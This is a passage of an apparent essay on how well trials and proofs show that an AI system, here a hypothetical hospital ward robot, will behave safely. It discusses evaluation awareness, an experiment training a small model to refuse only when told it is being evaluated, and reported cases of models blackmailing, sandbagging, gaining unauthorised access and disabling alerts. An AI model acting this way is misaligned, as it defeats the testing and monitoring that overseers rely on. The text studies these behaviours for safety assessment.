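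A hospital could use this method to find near misses. If a robot's language model would offer an unordered drug once in 5,000 attempts at the same situation, a single trial would almost certainly not reveal the problem. But the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, so Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too. A forecast that is accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong about much rarer ones.

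### Do 10,000 decisions count as 10,000 trials?

The formulas assume that p is the same on every trial and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think these assumptions are unwarranted for most software, because programs have memory and their surroundings change. In one of their examples, a program succeeds 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows, as the ward robot's clock could. Another program mishandles 29 February, so if it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for nearly four years before failing.

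Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that such examples violate the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agreed that tests of date-dependent software must sample the dates on which it will run, and called failing to do so a textbook mistake. They are right that the examples are no objection to the mathematics. But to avoid the mistake, a tester has to know that the date matters, and Daniels and Tudor point out how hard it is to identify everything a program depends on.

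Both sides accept that the model suits some systems. Emergencies at a nuclear reactor may be a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect how the software handles the next. Daniels and Tudor mention a software interlock with no memory, and the lock on the ward robot's drug drawer could be such an interlock.

The robot's 25 decisions in a night are less independent, because they share the same clock, charts and staff. Suppose a wrong clock makes every decision that night wrong. For faults of this kind, the hospital has 400 trials, not 10,000, and the 95% limit is 3 bad nights in 400. At that limit, an average of 15 robots in a fleet of 2,000 would have a bad night each night, making 375 wrong decisions between them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a cautious way to calculate limits when tests may be related, and applies it to self-driving cars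 by counting each mile as a trial.

### Failures, repairs and updates

If the robot fails during its trials, engineers will fix the fault and want to continue. Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the original test can be too lenient, even though it discards all the earlier successes, because it also ignores the failure. A supplier who kept repeating the test would eventually pass it, however bad the software was.

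They calculated how many trials the software needs in total for the same 99% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000. With the uniform prior, it needs 4,602 if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one and 8,402 if there are two. Software that fails on its 1,000th demand must therefore complete 5,635 more without a failure, which is longer than the original test. If the target is instead a forecast, such as an 82% chance of 1,000 demands without a failure, any failure makes the next test longer than the last. Neither calculation allows for a repair that makes the software worse, and a bad repair could make it worse by any amount.

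Updates raise the same problem even when nothing has gone wrong. Daniels and Tudor say that any change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* requires exactly the same software version, the same conditions of use and perfect detection of failures. It rejects relaxing these conditions slightly in exchange for slightly less confidence, because a small change can make software behave completely differently. On this view, a robot that gets an update every 30 nights never has a record of more than 750 decisions, and its 95% limit never falls below 1 in 250.

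Other researchers give old evidence partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new setting. The assessor begins with 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its target. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting alone, the confidence is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this figure to 89.9%. More scenarios from the old setting would hardly help, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much the old record can count. A hospital could treat an update to its robot in a similar way, but it would need a reason to think the new version was no worse, such as an inspection showing that the change affected only the robot's voice.

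### Judging whether a decision was ethical

It is much harder to tell whether a robot should have woken a patient than whether a reactor has shut down, and every undetected failure makes the record look better than it is. Suppose the ward robot's overseers notice only half of its failures. Their log with no failures then puts an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the chance of a *noticed* failure, so the limit for all failures is 6 in 10,000, or up to 30 a day across the fleet. If the overseers never notice a certain kind of failure, such as ignoring patients who cannot speak, more trials will not reveal it.

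Some outcomes are hard to judge because nobody knows what would otherwise have happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, that does not show that braking was necessary. Judging whether it was depends on a simulation of what would have happened if the car had not braked. Similarly, if the ward robot calls a nurse and the patient turns out to be comfortable, the call may have wasted her time or been a sensible precaution.

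Salako and Muhammad also found that recording only success or failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. For the car, they distinguish needless braking from a failure to brake. The hospital's log should likewise separate needless calls from missed ones, because four failures could mean four needless calls or four untreated patients.

The judges may also disagree about ethics. The four outside ethicists who tested the Andersons' program differed from it on 15% of answers. A claim that a robot acts wrongly less than once in 1,000 decisions means little if the judges disagree about one decision in ten. The hospital can avoid this by having the judges apply its written specification, such as the ten-minute limit for painkillers, but the trials then measure whether the robot complies with the specification, not whether the specification is right.

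Judging also takes time. If a nurse spent one minute on each decision, checking 3 million simulated decisions would take her nearly 30 years of full-time work. A language model could do it faster, but the hospital would need separate trials to measure how often it missed a failure.

### Rare dilemmas

Most of a ward robot's decisions are easy. Suppose only 1 in 2,000 involves a grave dilemma, such as a confused patient refusing a drug that he needs to survive the night. The 10,000 trial decisions then include about five dilemmas. The approximation 3/n is too crude for n = 5, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper limit of 45% on the error rate. The flawless record is therefore compatible with a robot that gets almost half of its dilemmas wrong, and a fleet that meets 25 dilemmas a day could mishandle 11 of them.

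The hospital can do better by staging dilemmas instead of waiting for them. The engineers who planned the reactor tests divided emergencies into types, such as a broken pipe, and varied details such as the size of the break. They kept each type as common in the tests as in real life, but a hospital could test rare types more often and allow for this in the calculation. If the robot handled 2,995 staged dilemmas without a mistake, the 95% limit for dilemmas would be 1 in 1,000. Dilemmas make up 1 in 2,000 decisions, so the robot would mishandle one at most once in 2 million decisions, or once every 40 days across the fleet, compared with 11 a day before. This result depends on the staged dilemmas being like real ones and on the estimate of how often real dilemmas occur.

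### What the stakes allow

These calculations favour the practical reading of Bringsjord and colleagues' objection to trials, that records are good evidence but often too weak for high stakes. They do not refute the sceptical reading, because they assume that p will be the same tomorrow as it was in the trials, which a sceptic questions. But anyone who grants that assumption has to accept that 10,000 flawless decisions are much better evidence than four, for which the 95% limit on p is 53%.

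The practical objection is very strong for a lethal dose. At a risk of 1 in a million per decision, 50,000 decisions a day would lead to a death every 20 days on average. At 1 in a billion, there would be one about every 55 years. The hospital cannot demonstrate either figure with ordinary trial nights, and could do so with a simulation only if it trusted both the simulation and the judge of its results.

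The objection is weak when mistakes are minor and staff can correct them. If the hospital would accept one unwelcome reminder in 100, it needs only 299 flawless reminders, which the robot could give within a few weeks. How reliable the robot must be also depends on how well people do the task now. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. If night staff now deliver one painkiller in 20 late, 59 punctual deliveries in a row would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the robot is late less often.

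Trials can be enough even for part of a very dangerous system, if other safeguards reduce what that part has to achieve. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a target of 1 in 1,000, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met it. Limiting the morphine in the ward robot's drawer would likewise allow a less demanding target for its software.

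A supplier can also expand a robot's use gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft: test flights support confidence in a small fleet for its first six months, and if nothing goes wrong, those months support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. With the uniform prior, 10,000 flawless decisions give a 90% chance that the next 1,111 will also be flawless, and each step completed without failure allows a slightly larger one. Going slowly does not make the software safer, since the chance of going from 10,000 flawless decisions to 450,000 without a failure is only about 2%, whatever the size of the steps. But if the first failure comes when three robots are in use instead of 2,000, the supplier can withdraw them before the same fault harms patients in other hospitals.

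## When behaviour in trials differs from behaviour in use

The ward robot's 10,000 flawless decisions support an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000 only if its trials resembled the nights it will work. If they did not, and patients come to harm soon after the robot goes into use, there are three possible explanations.

The situations may have differed. The trials took place in summer, when every patient had their own room. In winter the hospital puts two beds in each room. The robot never had to tell roommates apart in the trials, so it wakes the wrong person even though it follows the rule its engineers intended.

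The engineers may also have been wrong about the rule, thinking the robot had learned to look after patients when it had learned to avoid complaints from nurses. During the trials a nurse complained whenever a patient missed a dose, so both rules led to the same actions. If the hospital then hires agency nurses who don't know how to file a complaint, the robot may let patients miss doses.

Or the robot may respond to signs that it is being tested. Suppose an observer with a clipboard sat at the nurses' station on every trial night, and the robot brings doses on time only when it detects her. It can do this without understanding that she is there to test it. AI researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a system's behaviour depends on such signs.

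More trials of the same kind would not reveal any of these faults. Winter trials would reveal the confusion between patients, and trials without an observer would reveal the dependence on the clipboard. The complaint-avoiding robot is harder to detect, because someone has to think of the rival rule before they can design a trial that distinguishes it from the intended one.

### Goodman's riddle

Even if we set Hume's problem aside and assume that the future will resemble the past, it will do so only in some respects, so we also need to know which patterns we should expect to continue. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in the 1950s and called it the new riddle of induction.

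An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as contrived just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as blue if someone examines the object before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would complain that "green" mentions a time. His solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This favours "green", which has a long history of such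 use, over "grue", which has none.

The rival hypotheses are that the robot acts ethically and that it acts ethically only until condition C occurs. C might be a date, the observer's absence, or the first night on which the drawer holds enough morphine to kill. If C has not yet occurred, every entry in the trial log fits both hypotheses. Entrenchment is of limited help to the hospital here, because people have long predicted each other's conduct by calling each other honest or kind but have little experience of doing so with machines.

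### Arvan's argument about language models

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, uses rival rules of this kind to argue that researchers who try to make language models safe are attempting the impossible. Their goal is *alignment*, which means getting human values to guide what an AI system does. The argument has four steps:

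1. People can put a language model in an effectively unlimited number of situations.
2. Any evidence that researchers collect, whether by testing the model or by examining its neural network, comes from a tiny part of them.
3. Infinitely many rules fit that evidence, and many of them are harmful.
4. So researchers cannot reliably find out which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves.

Arvan imagines two models, one that has learned to tell humans the truth and another that has learned to do so only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but the example works with a later one. Arvan argues that programming a model with good goals does not help, because it may have learned a harmful interpretation of them. He adds that language models can reason strategically and recognise tests, so a misaligned one would probably hide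 its misalignment until it could do damage.

The third step is true, but the fourth does not follow from it, because infinitely many hypotheses can fit the evidence and still have a very small total probability. Suppose the hospital gives a total probability of 1% to rules under which the robot starts behaving badly at some date, with half of that on the first year, a quarter on the second, and so on. After five years of good conduct, infinitely many dates remain, but the hospital originally gave them only 1/32 of that 1%, or about 0.03%. A long record of good conduct is therefore evidence against such rules taken together.

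A flawless trial record is not evidence against the possibility that the robot acts wrongly in conditions the trials never included. Suppose that before the trials the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot always acts ethically, a 9% chance that it acts wrongly in one decision in 100, and a 1% chance that it acts ethically only while someone is observing. After 10,000 flawless decisions under observation, the probability of the second hypothesis is close to zero. The record was equally likely under the other two, so the ratio between their probabilities is still 90 to 1. The hospital is now 98.9% sure that the robot always acts ethically, and a million more observed decisions would not raise that figure noticeably.

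The conclusion then depends on whether 1% was a reasonable starting estimate. One reason for a low figure is that "acts ethically only while someone is observing" contains an extra clause, and nothing in training may have led the robot to learn it. Scientists prefer simple hypotheses for much the same reason. But Goodman's example shows that a rule can be simple in one language and complicated in another, and nobody chose the terms in which a neural network represents a ward. Some dangerous rules also need no extra clause. "Avoid complaints" is shorter than any decent account of nursing, and if the trainers rewarded whatever their overseers approved of, training favoured that rule as strongly as it favoured good nursing.

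The appeal to simplicity and training refutes the claim that no evidence can ever be good enough. But the hospital cannot estimate how likely the robot is to behave in use as it did in trials without knowing how the supplier trained it and what the training rewarded.

### Copper and nurses

Copper has conducted electricity in every experiment so far, but we would have seen the same results if it were going to stop conducting at the end of this year. If Arvan's fourth step were sound, nobody could rely on copper wire. So either the argument undermines all of science, or language models differ from copper in some way that matters.

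Unlike a copper wire, a language model may react to signs that someone is testing it. Physicists also have a well-tested theory that explains why copper conducts, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do in a new situation. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a wire, though it is still evidence.

People are a closer comparison. A nurse who has been honest for twenty years might still steal morphine once she has the only key to the cabinet. Hospitals give her the key anyway, partly because they have seen thousands of other nurses take on the same responsibility. A new model has few predecessors, and its developers may have trained it differently from all of them. Nurses also tend to misbehave one at a time, whereas 2,000 robots running the same network could all encounter condition C on the same night.

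Arvan accepts the comparison with people up to a point, and concludes that AI can be adequately aligned only in the way people are, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on deterrence also means inferring from past cases. Any record of a model responding to penalties also fits the rule "respond to penalties until you are strong enough to ignore them". If a record must rule out every rival rule before we can rely on it, Arvan's proposal fails along with safety testing.

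### A theorem about tests that a system can recognise

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem of evaluation awareness mathematically. An *evaluation regime* E is a finite test protocol. It determines the finite set H_E of histories (sequences of inputs and responses) that testers can observe. A *hypothesis* θ specifies how the system behaves in every possible history, including those outside the test. The system may also receive a signal z, such as the sight of the clipboard, that carries information about whether it is being tested. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that it takes action a, given history h and signal z.

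Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability:

> P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the test could produce

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers observe behaviour only in the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the system's actions depend on z.
- Two different hypotheses lead to the same behaviour throughout H_E but to different behaviour outside it.

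The two hypotheses are therefore indistinguishable under E, so no test in that regime can identify which is true. To prove this, we calculate the probability of a history by multiplying the probabilities of the testers' inputs and the system's responses, averaging over the signals the system might receive. The inputs have the same probabilities under both hypotheses because they come from the protocol, and the responses have the same probabilities by assumption, so each history has the same probability under both.

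The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which the theorem does not establish for any particular system. The conclusion would also follow for a robot with no evaluation awareness, such as the one tried only in summer. The usual remedy is to make the trial nights a random sample of real nights, so that a robot that often fails in use will probably fail in the trials as well. Evaluation awareness matters because it can defeat this remedy. If the observer comes on every trial night and on no other, the trials will never include a night without her, however many are run.

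Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the bridge, while in use they are there only half the time. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another takes a risky shortcut whenever it detects few of them. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taker 48.381%. The paper also describes an agent that cannot find its way without guardrails. It too would pass the tests and fail in use, though it has no second policy to switch to.

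A further result limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge. Let V be the largest possible difference between the two in the probability of any action or set of actions. Let I be the *mutual information* between the signal and the regime, which measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about whether a test is going on. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, and the regime affects the system only through the signal, then

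> V ≤ √(2I)

If the signal carries no information, I is 0 and behaviour cannot differ between trials and use. A signal that identified every test with certainty would have an I of about 0.69 nats (a unit of information). A signal with an I of 0.005 carries less than 1% as much information, but under the formula V can still be as high as 0.1. The actual V may be lower, since a system may ignore the signal.

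### The demonstration on a small model

To show that a real language model can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on about 1,500 examples. These taught it to output a label meaning "refuse" after an introductory message that announced an evaluation, and one meaning "comply" after a message that announced ordinary use. Using labels instead of full answers kept harmful text out of the experiment. The model chose the right label every time on prompts it had not seen in training. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation message would have concluded that it always refuses.

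Rewording the introductory messages broke the pattern. In 2,880 cases with new wording, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time, and in two thirds of cases it gave neither label. All but one of the labels it did give were "refuse", even when the message described ordinary use. The model had apparently learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd but seen the hidden behaviour only once.

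Santos-Grueiro uses the experiment to answer the appeal to simplicity, because ordinary training easily produced the two-sided rule. But the examples spelled the rule out, so any model able to fit them would have learned it. The experiment shows that training *can* produce such a rule, which gives a hospital good reason to ask who had access to the training data. It is little evidence of how often such a rule arises when nobody puts it in the training data.

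Santos-Grueiro regards benchmarks as valid measures of performance within the tested regime, and says the error is to extend the results beyond it. He does not claim that behavioural tests are useless or that compliance is a sign of deception. The theorem is not meant as a universal impossibility result, and the experiment does not measure the risk of real deployments.

The theorem also sets a stricter standard than a hospital needs, because it counts a hypothesis as verified only when every other one is excluded. Two hypotheses may differ only in which of two free nurses the robot calls, and the hospital doesn't need to rule out either. It needs good reason to think that the harmful hypotheses are improbable, and the theorem does not address their probabilities.

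### How well current tests predict conduct

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 language models in 904 scenarios designed so that behaving well had a downside. In one, a user pressed the model to withdraw a correct criticism of a business plan by mentioning his experience with start-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 24 models tested, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Petrova and Burden found negligible bias in its scores for Claude models. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

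The failures show that a model will give way under at least one kind of pressure. The passes are harder to interpret. People rated 100 of the scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism, but a scenario can look realistic to a person and still contain signs of a test that a model picks up. On 50 conversations, the AI judge also seldom agreed with human raters on which specific faults a model had committed, though their scores correlated closely (0.84).

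Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others. This gives some support to inferences from tested situations to untested ones. But it does not show whether models would behave the same way in situations that lack a feature common to all the scenarios, such as being a test.

Direct comparisons between tests and use are more useful to the hospital. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. So tests can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models with higher test scores still tended to behave better in use. If the same were true of ward robots, trials could help a hospital choose between two of them even while giving the wrong failure rate for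 both.

Results from well-known tests may also be less reliable because models may already know about the tests. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) recounts a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so in the original test, but Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have affected the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same concern about alignment benchmarks generally, because it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game them.

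Evaluation awareness also seems to be growing, at least in some models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the developer's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform on it.

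The signs can also mislead a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A ward robot that acts with less restraint in what it treats as an exercise could endanger patients if a technician leaves it in training mode overnight.

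### METR's review of a risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, a distinction close to Goodman's. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment of the first kind is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It claims only that the expected harm from the second kind is low.

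METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because training had aligned them or safeguards would hold. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

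The review was fairly brief and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The review is an informed opinion about the company's evidence, not a new measurement, but its reasoning is still useful. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it whether the risk was low or high. And a judgement that depends on what models cannot yet do has to be made again whenever they improve. Similarly, a hospital that relies on keeping too little morphine to kill anyone loses its reason for confidence if it starts to stock more.

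### Narrowing the possibilities

A hospital can exclude rival rules by varying its trials. If the robot still brings doses on time after the observer has gone home, it isn't following the rule "act ethically only while she is there". To make tests of language models more like real use, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a different model continue from the same point. It also uses AI agents as auditors, which alter a task, watch the response and try again. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. But simulated tools sometimes respond inconsistently, and newer models are better at noticing this.

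The hospital can also make real nights look more like trials. Santos-Grueiro's formula depends on how much the signs reveal about whether a trial is under way, and a clipboard at the nurses' station reveals nothing if it is there every night. Likewise, guardrails on every bridge would have kept the shortcut-taking agent out of the lava. This works only for signs that someone has identified. Even a very varied set of trials covers only the conditions that people thought of and could safely stage. As Arvan points out, no safety test has given a language model real power over humanity. The hospital therefore still has to infer that the robot will behave similarly in conditions the trials did not cover.

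Monitoring the robot at work avoids the question of whether trials resemble use, since the record comes from use itself. But it reveals failures only once patients have been exposed to them, and it can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the ones in its security tests and found three. It explains that this search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no others of similar severity. A system may even interfere with the monitoring by accident. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. Even complete monitoring covers only past use, and the hospital has to predict from it how the robot will behave on a future night.

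Inspecting the robot's internal workings can distinguish between rules that have produced identical behaviour. An engineer cannot search a neural network for a line of code that checks the date or detects an observer, but Santos-Grueiro suggests recording the network's internal activity along with its inputs and responses. If a model that always behaves well computes its answers differently from one that behaves well only in tests, the recordings may differ even when the answers are the same. He does not think current tools are good enough for firm guarantees.

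Such recordings also need interpreting. Researchers can train a *probe*, which is a small program that looks for a pattern of activity. They train it on cases where they know whether a model is being deceptive. When they apply it to a new case, they assume the pattern still means what it meant before. Goodman's riddle applies to the probe as well, because "detects deception" and "detects deception until condition C" fit the same training cases. Researchers can check the probe on more cases where they know the answer, but this only adds more trials.

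## Combining proofs and trials in one judgement

Suppose the supplier gives the hospital both a proof about the ward robot's program and the log of 10,000 flawless decisions. The two are hard to combine because the proof is evidence that the program has no faults, while the log is evidence that it seldom fails. Bertolino and Strigini found a similar split among people who assess critical software. The "statistical" camp wanted realistic testing or use, and the "perfectionist" camp wanted convincing signs that the software had no defects. The camps stated their requirements in different terms, so nobody could compare the requirements directly.

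### The probability of perfection

The rules for aircraft software raise the same puzzle. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that they set 57 objectives for software that is allowed to fail about once in 100,000 hours, 65 for once in 10 million hours, and 66 for once in a billion. Most of the objectives concern correctness, and it is not obvious why meeting one more objective should make software a hundred times more reliable.

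Rushby's solution comes from Bev Littlewood. The extra work makes people more confident that the software is *perfect*, meaning it will never fail in its stated conditions of use. Nobody can be certain of this, so an assessor gives it a probability, called the *probability of perfection*. One can picture it as the share that would never fail among all the programs that equally good teams might have written for the same job with the same methods.

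A program is perfect if it matches its specification and the specification is itself right, whereas correctness requires only the match. The hospital must therefore decide what counts as a failure. Here, a failure means an act that seriously wrongs a patient, such as giving him a drug he has refused. Where people cannot agree which act would be wrong, "perfect" has no clear meaning, and the hospital has to settle the question or keep the robot out of such cases.

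Since a perfect program never fails, the probability of failure on the next decision is

> P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the program is imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail on 1 decision in 1,000, the chance that it fails on a given decision is 1 in 10,000. A proof can lower the first number and trials can lower the second.

### Rushby's hazards

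How much a proof lowers the chance of imperfection depends on how proofs go wrong. The six conditions that a proof about the robot depends on are one way to divide up the doubt. Rushby's list is shorter, and he suggests figures for some of the hazards:

| Hazard | Example on the ward | Rushby's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are wrong | Nobody thought about patients who cannot speak | Leaves it out of the calculation |
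| The formal statements contradict each other | One rule requires an alert after every refusal, and another forbids alerts after midnight | Engineers can rule it out by exhibiting a case where all the statements hold |
| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | "Has refused" means "has ever refused" | 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof leaves something out | It covers the robot's decisions but not the code that matches wristbands to names | 1 in 10,000 |
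| The proof software accepts a false theorem | A bug lets a faulty step through | 1 in 100,000 or less |

Rushby ranks wrong formal statements as the top hazard, based on personal experience. He also cites a study in which researchers used software to check specifications, some from industry, that had never been checked that way, and found flaws in most. Engineers can reduce this hazard by trying to prove things that should follow from their formal statements. If they cannot prove that a patient who refused a pill yesterday may have one today, they have found the mistake about "has ever refused". People outside the field worry most about bugs in the proof software. All the major systems have had some, but Rushby knew of no false theorem that had come into wider use as a result.

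The figures are targets that he thinks careful work can reach, not measurements. They apply to small, simple programs, such as a backup that shuts something down. They add up to about 2 in 10,000, roughly twice his intended total, but each is only a rough order of magnitude, so the difference matters little.

Rushby's treatment of wrong requirements matters much more. He thinks they cause most failures of safety-critical software, but leaves them out because the requirements for a simple backup come straight from the safety argument for the whole system. If the backup's requirements are wrong, the whole system is in doubt, not just the backup. A hospital cannot leave out wrong requirements, because the ethical code is one of the robot's requirements.

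### The 10,000 decisions again

Suppose the hospital has allowed for all these hazards and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the robot is perfect. If the robot is imperfect, it fails on each decision with an unknown probability q. As before, assume that the trials are independent, realistic and correctly judged.

Before the trials, the chance of 10,000 flawless decisions was 0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, because a perfect robot was certain to manage it and an imperfect one might. The chance of 60,000 was 0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. Now that the first 10,000 have gone well, the chance that the next 50,000 will too is the second number divided by the first:

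> (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰)

The hospital does not know q, but it can find the value that gives the robot the lowest probability of getting through the next 50,000 decisions. If q were 1 in 100, an imperfect robot would almost certainly have failed in the trials, so the robot is almost certainly perfect. If q were 1 in a billion, even an imperfect robot would probably get through the next 50,000 decisions. The worst value is between these two. To find it, let x = (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so that the expression becomes (0.9 + 0.1x⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.54x⁵ + 0.05x⁶ = 0.09, so x is about 0.69 and q is about 1 in 27,000. At this value of q, an imperfect robot has a 69% chance of passing the trials but only a 16% chance of getting through the next 50,000 decisions, and the expression equals 0.94.

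So the fleet of 2,000 robots, which makes 50,000 decisions a day, has at least a 94% chance of a flawless first day. The uniform prior, which ignored the proof, gave 17%. The 94% bound still holds if an assessor spreads the belief about q over many values, because Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that no such spread gives a lower chance than the worst single value.

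They also warn against using the uniform prior for the imperfect robot, because it makes the result too optimistic even though its average failure probability is one half. A robot that failed that often would be very unlikely to pass the trials, so after successful trials the calculation almost rules out an imperfect robot and gives the fleet a 99.999% chance of a flawless day. The worst-case method avoids this overconfidence.

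The answer depends heavily on the 0.9:

| Probability of perfection before the trials | Worst-case chance of a flawless first day | Worst-case chance of a flawless first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.4% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Over a year the trials add almost nothing, because the fleet makes about 18 million decisions, and an imperfect robot could easily pass 10,000 trials and then fail on one of those decisions. The chance of a flawless year is therefore roughly the probability that the robot is perfect, which is 0.9. This holds even if the trials were unrepresentative. If an imperfect robot behaved well whenever an observer was present and failed on its first night alone, the chance of a flawless year would still be 90%, provided the 0.9 took such robots into account.

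More trials can make up for a weaker proof over short periods. If the probability of perfection were 0.5, the supplier would need about 200,000 flawless decisions, instead of 10,000, to reach the same 94% for the first day, and one robot would take 22 years to make that many.

A robot that passes every test may be perfect, or it may fail extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)* that, in the worst case, even endless successful tests do not change the probability that a system is perfect. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail in its working life. For a reactor that needs 100 emergency shutdowns in 50 years, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per shutdown gives a 99% chance of no failures. To have the same chance over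 one year, the robots could fail on no more than about 1 decision in 1.8 billion.

A single real failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method, because when a product reputed to have no design faults fails, sensible people withdraw it, look for the cause and make a new case for the repaired version.

### What could justify 0.9 or 0.5?

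Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence. One is that the same organisation used the same process to make similar products, and those were free of faults. By the formula already used for a software company's past successes, a supplier whose first eight robots were all perfect would get a probability of 0.9 that the ninth is too, and a supplier with no earlier robots would get 0.5. A probability of 0.5 may therefore reflect only ignorance, and it is far too high for a large program that nobody has verified.

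The other kind of evidence is about how many faults such programs usually contain and how many the checks catch. Suppose programs like the robot's have one serious fault on average before verification, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and verification catches each fault with a probability of 90%. The average then falls to 0.1, and the chance that no serious faults remain is e^(−0.1), or about 0.9. If the programs started with seven on average, that chance would be e^(−0.7), or about 0.5.

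Both kinds of evidence are hard to get. People can establish that an earlier robot worked for a long time and passed close inspection, but not that it was perfect. And a verifier's record of catching programming errors can't be used to estimate how often ethics committees choose the wrong rule.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A large neural network is too unlikely to be perfect for this method to help much. But the hospital can put a small verified program between the network and the robot's motors, and require only that program to be perfect.

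Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took the idea from the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it was perfect. That claim was more plausible for the simple backup, which could also shut the reactor down.

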